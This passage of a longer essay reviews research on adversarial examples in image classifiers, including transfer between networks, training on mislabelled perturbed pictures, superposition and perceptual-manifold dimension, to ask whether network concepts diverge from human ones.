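A trained network can also be fragile when only one property predicts the label. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) used pictures that were either all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel and the wrong label on 10% of them. A rule that checks overall brightness still classifies these pictures correctly when each pixel changes by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on 10,000 of them until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test picture.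 The network was still robust after one pass through the data, and it became fragile because it memorised wrong labels, not because it discovered a pattern that people had missed.

These results make adversarial examples much less surprising in a model whose concepts agree with human ones. They do not give a specific probability, such as 0.95, of finding adversarial examples in such a model, but they make it hard to argue that fragility alone is strong evidence that a model's concepts differ from human ones.

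### Attacks that transfer

Attacks often transfer from one network to another, whereas sensitivity left over from random starting weights would differ between networks. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis considers the idea that training stops at the first solution it finds, including any quirks, much as a hastily written program has bugs wherever nobody tested it. He sees a tension between this idea and transfer, because separately written programs would be unlikely to share the same bugs.

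Nakkiran measured transfer between CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each attack targeted a particular wrong class and counted as transferring only if a newly trained network gave that same class. About half of the ordinary max-norm attacks transferred, as did more than four-fifths of the l2 attacks.

He then searched for attacks that would not transfer. At each step, the search changed the picture to push the target network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks close to the right answer. These attacks fooled the target about 99% of the time but hardly ever fooled a network that had played no part in the search.

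The same network therefore has some weaknesses of its own and some that it shares with other networks. An ordinary attack uses information from only one network, yet it tends to find the shared weaknesses. Neither noise specific to one network nor the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues about pairs of classifiers can explain this tendency.

Adversarial examples that transfer from one network to another show that the networks have something in common that people lack. Transfer is much more likely if the networks' concepts differ from human ones than if the networks have human concepts and each makes its own independent errors. How much more likely it is than if the networks have human concepts with any kind of error, including shared errors, depends on what the networks have in common.

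### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

One candidate is a set of patterns in the pictures themselves. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value times the label is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each picture. For example, if the average is 0.3 and an attacker can shift the feature's value by 0.5 on every picture, the average falls to −0.2. The feature is useful but not robust, because under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

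Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature. An animal's ears have no special status for a network if some faint texture predicts the label equally well. To find out whether adversarial perturbations contain such textures, the researchers carried out the following experiment:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Assign each training picture a wrong class by a fixed rule, for example "deer" for every cat.
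3. Change the picture slightly so that the network labels it "deer", and record "deer" as its label.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered pictures with the right labels.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. A network that relied on the features people see would learn to label cats as deer and would get almost every test picture wrong. The network trained on this set correctly labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, where guessing would give 10%, and 64.4% of those from Restricted ImageNet. When the researchers picked the wrong classes at random, so that the visible content did not predict the label, the figures rose to 63.3% and 87.9%. Training on the original data gave 95.3% and 96.6%.

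In a companion experiment, they built training pictures that mostly kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with good accuracy both on unaltered test pictures and under attack. The pictures had as many dimensions as before, so dimension alone cannot be what makes ordinarily trained networks fragile. (An adversarially trained network had helped to make the pictures, but networks with other architectures gave the same result.)

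If a network used only human properties and its errors came from noise specific to that network, a new network trained on that noise would learn nothing about real deer. The result with wrong labels is therefore much more likely under divergence, and it comes closer than any other single observation to the five-to-one evidence in the example. Several critics have argued that it should count for less.

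Nakkiran repeated the experiment with his non-transferring attacks. In the table, "shifted labels" are the answers a network would learn from what people see, such as "deer" for a cat.

| Attack used to alter the training pictures | Share of attacks that transfer | Accuracy on the right labels | Accuracy on the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, max norm | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, max norm | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
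| Ordinary, l2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, l2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples exploit weaknesses specific to one network. They don't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful, so not every adversarial example depends on a real pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They had already found, with five architectures, that the better an architecture learned from the altered pictures, the more often attacks transferred to it. Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend. With ordinary max-norm attacks, the visible content still influenced the new network more than the perturbations did. With l2 attacks, the perturbations had slightly more influence, and Ilyas and colleagues report that perturbations dominated in their own experiments, so the balance evidently depends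 on the attack.

Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature empty, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Every dataset contains non-robust features by that definition, so the evidence that networks' concepts diverge from human ones has to come from the experiment, which shows that networks learn from these features.

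Another worry is that the perturbations contain faint traces of visible properties, such as a slight blue tint in a picture pushed towards "aeroplane". Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random wrong classes. That is a substantial share, but most of the accuracy could still come from elsewhere. In the version with a fixed rule, the original animal remains in every picture and points to the wrong label, so faint traces of the new class would have to outweigh it.

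Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, mislabelled an entire training set without changing the pictures, and trained a network on it that still did well on the original test. He treats the experiment with altered pictures as one case of learning from errors. If a network's mistakes carry information about how it sorts pictures in general, a second network could learn the human properties from them too. That makes the altered-picture result less surprising under the agreement hypothesis and lowers the five-to-one figure by an amount nobody has measured. Wallace's account does not explain very well the difference in Nakkiran's table, where every training picture is an error of the first network but the second network learns only from the transferable errors.

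*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, concludes that networks rely on real patterns that people overlook. It suggests that we may miss them because our vision is less acute or because we cannot grasp fine detail spread across a whole picture. It also reports that people asked to guess which label a computer would give an adversarial image scored well above chance on most images, so the patterns may not be wholly foreign to us.

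Two observers can rely on different cues and still have the same concept. One birdwatcher may recognise a wren by its song and another by its shape, and both are thinking of wrens. If a recording played from an empty bush, they would correct each other. An ordinary image network has no such second check, so when its cue conflicts with the visible animal, it classifies by the cue. This counts as a divergence from human concepts by the same-feature standard, but not necessarily by the standard of accuracy on natural pictures.

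### Why a learner might settle for fragile patterns

Networks may use fragile patterns because robust ones are too hard to find, as in the artificial task of Bubeck and colleagues. Their theorem covers algorithms that learn from averages over the data. These can be averages of any quantity, but each has a small error. Most common training methods work this way, including the gradient descent used for neural networks.

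For any two distances M and ε, however large M and however small ε, they construct a task with these properties:

- An efficient algorithm can learn an accurate classifier from a moderate number of examples.
- A classifier that withstands l2 changes of size M exists, and a moderate number of examples contain enough information to identify it.
- An algorithm that learns from averages needs exponentially many questions to find a classifier that withstands changes of even size ε, although each answer is exponentially precise.

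The construction starts with bell-curve noise in d dimensions and places two well-separated distributions, one per class, in a few randomly chosen directions. Many of their averages match those of the bell curve, so measuring averages reveals almost nothing about which directions were chosen. The theorem does not cover methods that don't rely on averages, such as copying the label of the nearest training example, but the authors suspect that this method would also need exponentially many examples.

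The theorem attributes adversarial examples to computational limits, but it also describes one way for divergence to arise. In the constructed task, an efficient algorithm finds a rule that responds to different properties of the input than the robust rule does. Both rules are right on nearly all the data, but a tiny change to the input can reverse the first rule's answer without changing the robust rule's. If photographs posed a problem of this kind, we should expect networks to diverge from any robust standard, including human vision.

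Nobody has shown that adversarial examples reveal non-human concepts. People recognise photographs robustly, so some feasible process has produced a robust rule for that task, although evolution took far longer than any training run.

The geometric reply depends on only one of the four explanations that Bubeck and colleagues list, namely that no robust classifier exists. The other three (too little data, too much computation required, the wrong algorithm) all imply that a better rule exists but the network has not found it.

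### The right features, packed too tightly

The most promising recent alternative to divergence is that adversarial examples arise from the way networks store features. A layer with 500 units has 500 dimensions, but it can represent thousands of features if each has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It works because few features are present in any one picture, so the overlaps usually cause little trouble.

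An attacker can combine many small overlaps between features into a large effect. Suppose 400 other features each overlap with "car" by 0.05. Raising one of them by 0.05 changes the reading for "car" by only 0.0025, but raising all 400 by that amount changes it by 1, as much as a real car might.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies this in an artificial task. Each input lists the evidence for each of several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, but it still classifies more than 95% of inputs correctly. An attack counts as successful only if the network's answer changes while the right answer stays the same, so every success is a real error.

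In the best attack, the change to each input value is proportional to how far its direction inside the network points from the old class towards the new one. The attack therefore also alters evidence for classes unrelated to either. A standard search found perturbations that closely matched this prediction. Their cosine similarity to it (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) ranged from 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions to 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random perturbations.

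How often attacks transferred between two networks depended on how similarly the networks had arranged their features. The rate rose from 5% for networks with different arrangements to 98% as the arrangements became more alike. Correlations in the data influence the arrangement, so networks trained on similar data tend to arrange their features similarly.

Here the networks use only the right evidence, yet they have adversarial examples, and the attacks can transfer almost perfectly. Transfer is therefore not improbable if networks share human concepts, provided that they pack their features in similar ways. One could object that a network whose reading for "car" changes with evidence for something else does not quite use the same features as people. It resembles the ellipsoid network on the two spheres, which used the right quantities but weighted them wrongly.

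Superposition is also a geometric explanation of adversarial examples, but it differs from the geometric reply because the cause is too few dimensions inside the network rather than too many in the input.

It is unclear how much superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability in ordinary image networks. Stevinson and colleagues found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers, but they had built a narrow layer into those classifiers. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and they see their account as a complement to explanations based on the data.

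Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider superposition a possible main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 units and varied how often each feature appeared. Rarer features led to more superposition, and the networks became more vulnerable as superposition increased, except for a dip in vulnerability where pairs of features shared a dimension in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, cutting the average overlap between features by about half.

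The evidence from real networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis fitted a sparse autoencoder to each of several versions of ResNet18 trained to resist attacks of different strengths. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs the first one's activity from a small number of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Under a strong attack, the number of active features in the last stage rose from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack hardly changed it. Gorton and Lewis have no way to alter superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changes, so they cannot estimate how much superposition contributes to vulnerability to attacks.

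Gorton and Lewis also suggest that the perturbations in the experiment with wrong labels contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right. If so, a new network could learn from the perturbations without relying on any pattern foreign to people. They did not test this explanation, and their paper does not explain in detail how the combinations would help with unaltered pictures. For now, the experiment still favours divergence, but less strongly than it would if hidden patterns in the data were the only proposed explanation.

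### What a network accepts as a cat

A more recent argument for divergence uses inputs that need not be close to real photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually above 90%. To sample it, they start from uniformly random static and change the picture in small steps that raise the network's confidence, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1, until the confidence passes the threshold.

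They measure the size of the manifold mainly by its participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal components, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

It equals 1 if the samples vary in a single direction, and the full number of dimensions if they vary equally in all of them.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of one class. A second estimate of dimension, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the researchers conclude that networks confidently place exponentially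 many pictures in a class where people would not. They also propose this as the origin of adversarial examples, because a set that fills so much of the space must come close to every picture.

However, a set can have a high dimension and still fill very little of the space. A cube with sides of 0.01 has a participation ratio of 3,072 if we sample it evenly, but it fills only one part in 10⁶¹⁴⁴ of the space of CIFAR-10 pictures. A network cannot be more than 90% confident in two classes at once, so the manifolds of the ten classes can each fill at most a tenth of the space on average. A set could be far smaller than that and still lie close to most static. By the isoperimetric inequality for the unit cube, half of all possible pictures are within an l2 distance of about 2.5 from any set that fills one part in 10 billion of the space.

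The measured ratios are also almost exactly the same as those of the static the search starts from. A million pictures of pure static would give an estimate of about 3,063 on CIFAR-10 and about 131,000 on ImageNet. For ordinary networks, then, the ratio mostly reflects how little the search changes the static before it succeeds. This shows that static has adversarial examples too, but it does not independently explain why photographs have them.

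Another weakness of the comparison with people is that the photographs in a dataset are only some of the pictures that people would accept as cats. People also recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise in every pixel, and those pictures vary in all 3,072 directions, so the full set of pictures that people accept strictly has as many dimensions as the space itself. This does not close the gap in participation ratio, though. If pixel values in the photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.25, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 raises the ratio only from 10 to about 11. Noise as strong as the photographs' own variation would raise it to about 40. Drawings, silhouettes and unusual colours would raise it further, but nobody can sample the human set by the same method, because that would require a gradient for human confidence.

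The result for the image encoder CLIP is hard to interpret as a fact about concepts. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, and Salvatore and colleagues set the threshold at a similarity of 0.6. Photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with a simple description, and static reaches about 0.25. The set meant to represent "a photo of a bedroom" therefore leaves out ordinary photographs of bedrooms. Its participation ratio was over 135,000, and a string of random letters gave a similar value. Random letters correspond to no concept, so the figure must mostly reflect how easily a search can move the encoder's output, not what CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

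They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. More robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, and searches that started from static had to travel farther to reach them. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250. For one class, they also started searches from photographs, and the distances were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern.

The two hypotheses predict this pattern about equally strongly. A network that resists small changes must have more distant boundaries, at least around photographs, so the search takes longer and has more chances to replace the static with something less varied. The fixed threshold of 90% confidence adds to the effect. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even about test pictures they classify correctly, so the threshold excludes many of those pictures.

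The samples are more informative than their dimension. Those from ordinary networks look like static. A few from the most robust networks are recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer, and they come from the classes with the lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 140 in one network. If a network sorts pictures by properties that people use, pushing static towards "horse" should tend to produce something like a horse, so these samples are evidence that those networks use human properties for those classes. The static from ordinary networks is weaker evidence that they use different properties from people, because a search that succeeds after a short step ends before any shape can appear, whichever properties the network uses.
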